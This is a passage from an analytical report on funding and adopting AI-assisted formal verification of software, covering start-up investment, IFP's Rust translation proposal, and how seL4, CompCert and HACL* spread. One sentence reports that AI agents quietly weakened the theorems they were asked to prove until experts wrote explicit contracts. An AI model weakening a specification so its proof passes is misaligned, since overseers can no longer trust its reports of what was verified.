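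The US government pays for research through DARPA. Its expMath programme, which aims to build AI that can help with professional mathematics, runs for three years from January 2026. HigherGov (2025) notes that DARPA hasn't disclosed the programme's total funding. UCLA's team, one of 13 university teams, has a $5 million contract (UCLA Samueli, *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract*). DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds research on translating C code into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors.

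The table also includes a proposal that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, set out in *The Great Refactor* (2025).

| Source | Sum | Date | Purpose | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295 million | September 2024–November 2025 | Mathematics, now also C programs and chip designs | Aristotle |
| Axiom | $200 million | March 2026 | Mathematics, then software | Perfect score on the 2025 Putnam |
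| &Truth | $70 million | October 2026 | Software in many languages | No benchmark results at launch |
| Four smaller start-ups | $49.8 million | February–November 2026 | Code or answers that come with proofs | Early products |
| Theorem | Unclear | | Software verification | No-crash proofs for 123 libraries, with Anthropic |
| Logical Intelligence | Unclear | | Software verification | In development |
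| AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million | 2025–2026 | Tools, data and research for AI in mathematics | 29 grants in the first round |
| Lean FRO | Unclear | Ongoing | Maintaining Lean | The language behind most AI proofs |
| Signal Shot | Unclear | April 2026 | Verifying Signal | Under way |
| DARPA's expMath | $5 million to one of 13 teams | 2026–2028 | AI for research mathematics | Teams selected |
| DARPA's TRACTOR | Unclear | Under way by August 2025 | Translating C into Rust | An experimental translator from Intel |
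| The Great Refactor | $100 million (proposed) | August 2025 | Moving 100 million lines of code to Rust before 2030 | Proposal only |

Without the proposal, the known sums add up to about $651 million. ARIA's £59 million programme adds roughly $80 million. By comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the four firms planned to invest $725 billion in a single year. At that rate, they would spend $651 million in about eight hours.

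However, the $651 million accumulated over 27 months, from September 2024 to November 2026. That comes to about $290 million a year, or 0.04% of the four firms' annual figure. The total also leaves out whatever AI companies spend on verification themselves, and some of the $725 billion pays for the computers that write proofs. So the comparison is a poor measure of the effort going into verification, but it shows that the industry could afford far more.

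### What more money for provers would buy

Harmonic, Axiom and &Truth account for about 87% of the $651 million, and all three build AI that searches for proofs. They didn't need philanthropists, because venture investors funded them in the hope of making a profit. They have to compete with general-purpose models. One such model verified the Lean version of zlib, and Claude models wrote the proofs about curve25519-dalek and the 123 open-source libraries.

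&Truth claims that AI can make formal verification at least 100 times faster, and that its own software adds another factor of 100. As Kim notes, the company published no benchmarks to support this. But suppose both claims are true for a project that takes people 12 months: three to write the specification, eight to find the proof and one to install the result. AI would cut the eight months to about 2.4 days, and &Truth's software would cut that to about 35 minutes. The project would still take about four months, only 2.4 days less than with AI alone.

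The extra speed would help more with upkeep. Developers who change their code every day can't wait 2.4 days for each new proof, but they can wait 35 minutes. Most changes affect only part of a proof, so the real waits would be shorter. Apple, which verified one of its encryption libraries, already has to be conservative about updating it because audits take so long, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. By contrast, Bhargavan says that automatic checks at Signal rerun the proofs about part of its code and flag any change that breaks them, and that Signal's own engineers can maintain the proofs in their normal work.

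Grants for AI mathematics have less to do with critical systems. DARPA (2025) said that applications such as software verification would not count in the evaluation of its expMath program. Some mathematical skill does seem to carry over to verifying code. The Indian Express reports that Axiom's AI learned from mathematical proofs and then, according to the company, scored highly on a code verification benchmark. But AI companies were already training their models on mathematics, so most of this carry-over would probably have happened without DARPA.

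If a donor gives $10 million to a company that has already raised $295 million, the company's total funding goes up by 3.4%. Even if the company then worked 3.4% faster, it would finish a year's work only about 12 days early.

A funder would probably do better to pay for specifications, because they keep their value as AI improves. Even the $467 proof of curve25519-dalek relied on contracts that people had supplied. AI will get better at drafting specifications too, but somebody will still have to confirm that they describe the intended behavior.

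Signal Shot is useful by this standard if it gets people to agree on what Signal should guarantee. But Signal is hardly neglected. Less than seven months after Signal Shot launched, DeepMind had proved important properties of Signal's core, and it isn't clear that Signal Shot contributed. Signal Shot could save more time on the parts DeepMind left out, such as group messages.

### The Great Refactor

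The Great Refactor targets software that no single company has much reason to fix. IFP wants a new nonprofit to use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code, mostly in C and C++, into Rust. In Rust, the faulty copy routine would stop at the end of the buffer instead of overwriting the memory after it. IFP cites an estimate that memory errors account for about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, so translation would deal with a large share of the flaws, though it wouldn't prove that a program does what people want.

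The project would cost about $100 million over five years. In the proposal's summary, the US government would pay all of it, but in the detailed recommendations, the government would pay $50–75 million and industry would pay 30–40% of the total.

That is a dollar a line, and IFP expects about 70% of the money to go to expert staff. If each expert costs $250,000 a year, $70 million buys 280 years of work, or 560,000 hours. The staff would have to get through about 180 lines an hour, including the time they spend choosing libraries and helping maintainers switch. Nobody can carefully review new code that fast, so most of the checking that the translations behave like the originals would have to be automatic.

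The translation itself could be cheap. ITPro's *1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code* describes a Microsoft engineer's plan to eliminate the company's C and C++ by 2030. At the headline's rate, one engineer could translate 100 million lines in just over eight years. Current tools are probably far from that rate. daily.dev says they can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with oversight, so someone would have to divide the code into at least 20,000 pieces. Microsoft has no plans to rewrite Windows with AI, according to the ITPro article.

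IFP wants AI to translate the code and improve its structure at the same time. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* recommends a safe and correct translation first, because safe code is easier to improve later. Intel's approach seems wiser, since checking that two programs behave the same way is easier when they have the same structure.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that 0.5% of vulnerabilities get exploited at a cost of $4.8 million each, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. The average cost of a memory error is then

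$$0.005 \times \$4{,}800{,}000 + \$3{,}000 = \$27{,}000,$$

so saving $2 billion means removing about 74,000 of them, or one for every 1,350 lines. The first assumption matters most. If attackers exploit only 0.05% of vulnerabilities, the average cost falls to $5,400 and the saving to $400 million, which is still four times what the project would cost.

The schedule is harder to defend. The plan takes three to five years, so a project started in January 2027 would finish before 2030 only if it took three years. Translating the most important libraries first would protect some users much sooner.

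AI has also produced an alternative since IFP's proposal. Smith describes how Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of compiled code from existing libraries, so nobody has to switch to a new library. Rust's advantage is that its compiler rechecks the memory rules whenever someone changes the code. A rewrite therefore makes most sense for libraries still in active development, and a proof for old ones that rarely change.

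### Are paying customers enough?

Companies may do much of this work without public money. People who use AI to write code need to know whether that code has bugs, and an investor at Menlo Ventures gave this as a reason for backing Axiom. Some companies are moving towards critical systems. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic's Aristotle can now verify programs in C, the language of much old software. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said that Aristotle recreated some of its reactor's control software in four hours from a single paper and a 254-word prompt.

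Companies also give some of their work away. &Truth plans to release its basic libraries as open source, and Anthropic worked on 123 libraries that it doesn't sell.

The laboratory in the fusion example had a research paper to work from, but a water utility whose controller came from a company that closed 20 years ago may have no description of the software. The utility is also a much less attractive customer than a chip maker.

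The four smaller start-ups give some idea of who is expected to pay:

- Pramaana Labs raised $27 million and is starting with tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026).
- Lanyon AI (2026) announced $10.6 million and is targeting aerospace, propulsion and nuclear energy.
- Midas raised $10 million and lists biotech, defence, hardware, finance and computing infrastructure, as BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right* reports.
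- Sequent raised $2.2 million to prove that software obeys its safety rules. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, names Tallinn's investment firm as a backer.

Some of these industries are critical and can also afford to pay. Start-ups need paying customers, since investors won't support them forever. LexisNexis describes Harmonic as having been "pre-revenue" when it raised its last $120 million.

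Open-source libraries have a further problem, which is that the benefits are spread too thinly. Suppose it costs $100,000 to verify a library, and the proof would save each of 1,000 companies $1,000 a year. Together they would get their money back in about five weeks. But no single company will spend $100,000 to save $1,000 a year, and each would prefer that another one paid. IFP gives Log4j as an example of a library that a great many organizations relied on and a handful of volunteers maintained. A flaw in it exposed critical systems around the world in 2021. (It wasn't a memory error, so a translation into Rust wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.)

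Customers who can afford formal verification may still buy something else. Inc. Russia reports that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Antithesis has an interest in telling this story, but it fits what happened with zlib.

Commercial and public projects also compete for a small number of experts. Sun, who led the work on CryptoProver, joined &Truth in August. Ullrich (2026), a Lean developer, became its Chief Lean Officer in October while keeping his role at Lean FRO. Their work at &Truth may improve tools that everyone can use, but it leaves experts less time for systems such as pump controllers when they are working on a paying customer's chip.

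Commercial demand is probably enough to get chips, finance and new software verified, but probably not old controllers and volunteer-run libraries. Public money has the best chance of changing the order where no customer will pay for the proof, because without that money the proof might come many years later or not at all.

A donor could verify 1,000 neglected libraries fairly cheaply. If each needs as much computing as curve25519-dalek did, the proofs would cost $467,000. If an expert spends 100 hours on each specification at $150 an hour, the specifications would cost $15 million. Curve25519-dalek was an unusually favourable case, but even if the proofs cost 20 times as much, the specifications would still be the larger expense, and the whole project would cost about $24 million, less than 4% of the $651 million. The donor would also have to keep paying people to update the specifications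 and proofs as the libraries change, and venture investors have little reason to take over those payments.

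## From available tools to use in critical infrastructure

Even a well-funded proof protects nobody until operators run the software it covers. Researchers finished several useful pieces of verified software long before AI could help, and their history gives some idea of how long adoption takes. A verified operating-system kernel and a verified compiler spread slowly over many years, but verified encryption code reached hundreds of millions of people within months.

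### The kernel in the helicopter

seL4's developers announced its proof in 2009. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the team spent about two person-years designing and writing some 10,000 lines of C, and 11 more proving them correct. Speed wasn't much of a problem. The kernel took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for an unverified rival.

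DARPA then used seL4 in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the programme behind the quadcopter that expert attackers couldn't break into. The attackers, known as the Red Team, could read all the source code and design documents. But they had no physical access to the vehicles, and the programme assumed the hardware worked correctly.

Within six weeks, the Red Team found serious flaws in all of the original vehicles. For example, it connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Researchers then spent 16 months rebuilding the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new version was memory-safe and would discard any message without valid credentials. The Red Team spent another six weeks on it and found no way in. At that point, the more secure version could do only about 80% of the original's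 navigation between GPS waypoints.

The next phase is more relevant to old infrastructure, because the researchers deliberately left some unverified software in place. They worked on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. On each, seL4 divided the main mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran Linux and an ordinary camera application.

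This time the Red Team started with administrator access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. It could wreck the camera application, but it couldn't get out of the partition or interfere with the flying. It also failed to break in remotely. The Red Team attacked from inside the Linux partition during flight as well, but only on the quadcopter. In the helicopter's flight test, the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

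Fisher and colleagues call this a *cyber-retrofit* and compare it to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. A utility could similarly put a verified gateway between an old pump controller and the network. The controller would still have its bugs, but a remote attacker would have to get past the gateway to reach them.

The helicopter flew about six years after the seL4 proof. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would then require proofs, and that suppliers would reuse their new skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Eight years later, Kleppmann still found formal verification uncommon among engineers who build medical devices, so success against the Red Team wasn't enough to create much demand.

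### A compiler waits for approval

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. Xavier Leroy published it in 2006, and the compiler and its proof together took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons it took so much less work than seL4: the specification is short, and a compiler works in separate stages, so its developers could prove one stage at a time.

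CompCert's proof held up well under testing. In 2011 John Regehr reported that randomly generated programs had exposed 325 bugs in C compilers. The few in CompCert were in a part that nobody had verified yet and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's team found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, but found none there in CompCert after about six processor-years of searching.

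People were still working in 2017 to get CompCert approved for aviation, 11 years after Leroy published it. The aviation standard DO-178 requires developers to qualify a compiler like this before relying on it. A manufacturer also had to accept code that ran about 12% slower than code from the popular compiler GCC at a common setting. Critical industries do sometimes accept these drawbacks. The engine maker MTU adopted CompCert for controllers of emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

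### Why encryption code spread faster

Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* lists HACL*, a verified encryption library, among the field's great achievements, along with seL4 and CompCert. HACL*'s researchers described it in a 2017 paper, and that November Mozilla shipped its code for Curve25519, a method of agreeing on secret keys, in Firefox 57. Google began using verified code from a different project in Chrome in 2018, and the Linux kernel included verified Curve25519 code in 2020.

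| Software | Published | Later milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 2009 | Flight on a test helicopter, about 2015 | About 6 years |
| CompCert | 2006 | Aviation approval still under way in 2017 | At least 11 years |
| HACL*'s Curve25519 | 2017 | Release in Firefox, November 2017 | Months |

The intervals aren't quite comparable, because the Firefox release delivered verified code to ordinary users, while the helicopter was only a trial. This difference makes the contrast even larger.

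One reason for the difference is that verified encryption code is a drop-in replacement. The standard specifies the exact output for each input, so a browser can switch to the new code without any change to the websites it connects to. Adopters of seL4 have to rebuild the rest of the system around it, as the HACMS researchers did. Encryption code can also be verified without slowing it down. One verified hash function that Fisher and colleagues list was as fast as the OpenSSL version its developers compared it with.

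The other reason is that very few people had to agree to use the code. Once Mozilla's engineers did, automatic updates delivered it to everyone with Firefox. Each utility, however, has to decide for itself whether to install a verified controller. If each has a 20% chance per year of deciding to install one, about a third ($0.8^5$) still won't have decided to after five years.

Cloud companies have a similar advantage because they run their own software. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* says that Amazon runs automated reasoning every time it deploys a new version of S3, its storage service.

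But Curve25519 is a tiny part of a browser, and verifying it did not remove bugs from the rest of Firefox. Galois describes the results of the period as "islands of trust". The verified encryption code spread quickly partly because it was so small.

### How long old equipment stays

An industry can be slow to respond to security flaws when the software is inside a physical product, as the car industry was. In 2010, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that someone who plugged into a car's diagnostic port could replace the software on all its computers. In 2011 they did it without touching the car, in one case with a song that triggered a buffer overflow in the CD player. In 2015 two other researchers took control of a Jeep on a highway while a reporter was driving it, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. According to Fisher and colleagues, the 2015 demonstration revealed no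 fundamentally new security problem, and the recall came about four years after researchers had shown that this sort of attack worked remotely.

Industrial equipment lasts a long time too. NIST's guidance on control systems gives a typical component life of 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. If a utility's controllers are evenly spread in age and it replaces each one after 15 years, two-thirds of them will still be unverified five years after it starts buying only verified ones.

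Patching a system can be faster than replacing it, but patches also have to wait for a convenient time. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and patches come out at random times, a finished patch waits six months on average before anyone installs it, and better AI doesn't change the date of the shutdown.

Company software is often even older than the equipment. According to The Star's *The race to fix ageing computer systems heats up with AI’s help* (2025), McKinsey found that up to 70% of the software at Fortune 500 companies was at least two decades old. Programmers who upgrade mainframes can spend months reading code to work out what it does, and AI should help a lot with that.

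### What practitioners say gets in the way

The best-known barrier used to be a shortage of experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that estimated fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were experts in formal methods. They also list other barriers, including the effort that proofs require, delays in bringing products to market, slower software, and assumptions that turn out to be false.

Nine years later, slides from a US conference on high-confidence software (HCSS, 2026) list similar reasons why formal methods have been difficult to bring into defence systems. Government and industry lack people with the right skills, many people wrongly believe that the cost and delay must be prohibitive, and no clear policy rewards adopting the methods. Verification experts also have to coordinate closely with development teams that use different tools.

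AI can reduce the effort of proving, and therefore some of the need for experts. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, a November study of AI agents that translated numerical software into Lean, suggests which experts will still be scarce.

In that 2026 study, the agents were good at individual proofs once people had set the overall structure, but unreliable at designing the structure themselves. Results improved most when experts wrote explicit contracts, which stopped the agents from quietly weakening the theorem.

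Persuasion also matters. When an engineer at Amazon wanted colleagues to try model checking, a formal method that explores every state of a design, he called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" to avoid putting them off with the name. Fisher and colleagues report that this helped the method spread. The AI proofs of 2026 may help more, because an AI verified a library overnight, showing that verification doesn't always take years.

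The lack of guidance needs a different remedy. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), which draws on discussions with more than two dozen experts, proposes a series of technical meetings, in cycles of four to six weeks, to produce concrete advice for infrastructure operators. That pace suits AI much better than the usual pace of setting standards, but operators can ignore the advice.

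### Keeping a proof valid

Verified software also needs upkeep, and AI has already saved people a lot of this work. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a proof about copying memory safely that he wrote seven years earlier in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the newest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days. With a few high-level hints, an AI agent did it in about an hour, most of which was spent running the prover.

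If developers release a new version every week, and each release breaks a proof that takes an engineer three days to repair, the repairs take 156 working days a year, well over half of one engineer's time. If a computer could make each repair in an hour, they would take only 52 hours of computing a year.

Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and his example was favourable because the old code already contained detailed explanations of why it was correct. In another experiment AdaCore describes, an agent made no meaningful progress at first, partly because the code was badly structured for proof. An engineer then worked with the agent on and off for a couple of weeks, and they proved much of the code free of run-time errors. Old industrial software probably resembles the second example more than the first.

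Developers may also settle for weaker guarantees that they can recheck quickly. By 2017 Facebook was using a tool called Infer that could check a change to its apps in under ten minutes, and developers had to deal with any problem it found before they could merge the change. It ruled out only a few kinds of error, but did so daily for millions of lines of code.

### Certification, procurement and liability

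A regulator may have to approve a verified controller before anyone can use it, and again after any change. Fisher and colleagues point out that manufacturers already spend heavily to follow the careful development process that rules such as DO-178 require. If regulators accepted proofs in place of some of that work, verification could improve quality and perhaps reduce costs. AI can prepare the evidence, but the regulator would still have to judge the specification and the machine model.

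Buyers could create demand by asking for proofs in their contracts. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the "gold standard" for high-assurance software, but that endorsement doesn't oblige suppliers to use them. Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) proposes using formal methods for the office and control systems of companies where an attack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. These companies are a sensible place to start because there are relatively few of them.

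Some new rules will help less directly. Starting in 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to build in security and provide a way to report flaws, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. Manufacturers can meet these requirements without a formal proof, though a proof may be a convenient way to show that they took care.

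Liability would change the calculation more. Suppose a controller has a 1% chance of causing $200 million of damage, an expected loss of $2 million. A proof that halves the chance saves $1 million on average, well above its $300,000 cost. But if the manufacturer isn't liable for the damage, it pays for the proof while its customers save the $1 million. Fisher and colleagues think that making software companies liable for the damage their bugs cause could make verification a very good investment.

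### A proof finished today

Suppose two teams each finish a proof in December 2026. One is about a new encryption component for a messaging app, and the other is about a new gateway that protects the controllers in a power grid. Here is a rough guess at what happens next:

| Stage | Messaging app | Power grid | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the proved code into a product | 1 month | 12 months | Most of it |
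| Test it and get approval | 1 month | 12 months | Preparing the evidence |
| Buy it | None | 12 months | Very little |
| Install it | 1 month | 36 months | Very little |
| Total | 3 months | 72 months | |

The app's users would have the verified component by March 2027, but the grid wouldn't get its last gateway until December 2032. These figures are assumptions, and a determined government could shorten several of them. But even if AI completed the first two stages instantly, the grid wouldn't get its last gateway until December 2030. It might be better to install the gateways at the most important sites first. On the original schedule, the first tenth of the sites would have theirs by about April 2030.

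The grid would take much longer if the proof were about a new controller and utilities installed it only when an old one wore out. If the new controller went on sale after two years and the old ones lasted 15 years, utilities would have replaced half the old ones by mid-2036 and the last one at the end of 2043.

People can avoid all of this by verifying code that operators already run. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because it was much harder than writing code and proof together. The AI proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries have weakened that advice. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, with the AI company Math, Inc., to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard in the Linux kernel. WireGuard creates encrypted connections, and some industrial control systems use it. If the proof succeeds without changes to the code, operators won't have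 to install anything.

If an attempted proof succeeds without uncovering a bug, the code is only as safe as it was before, although operators would know that they could rely on it and developers could keep later changes from breaking it. The attempt improves security most when it uncovers a bug, but every operator then has to install the fix.
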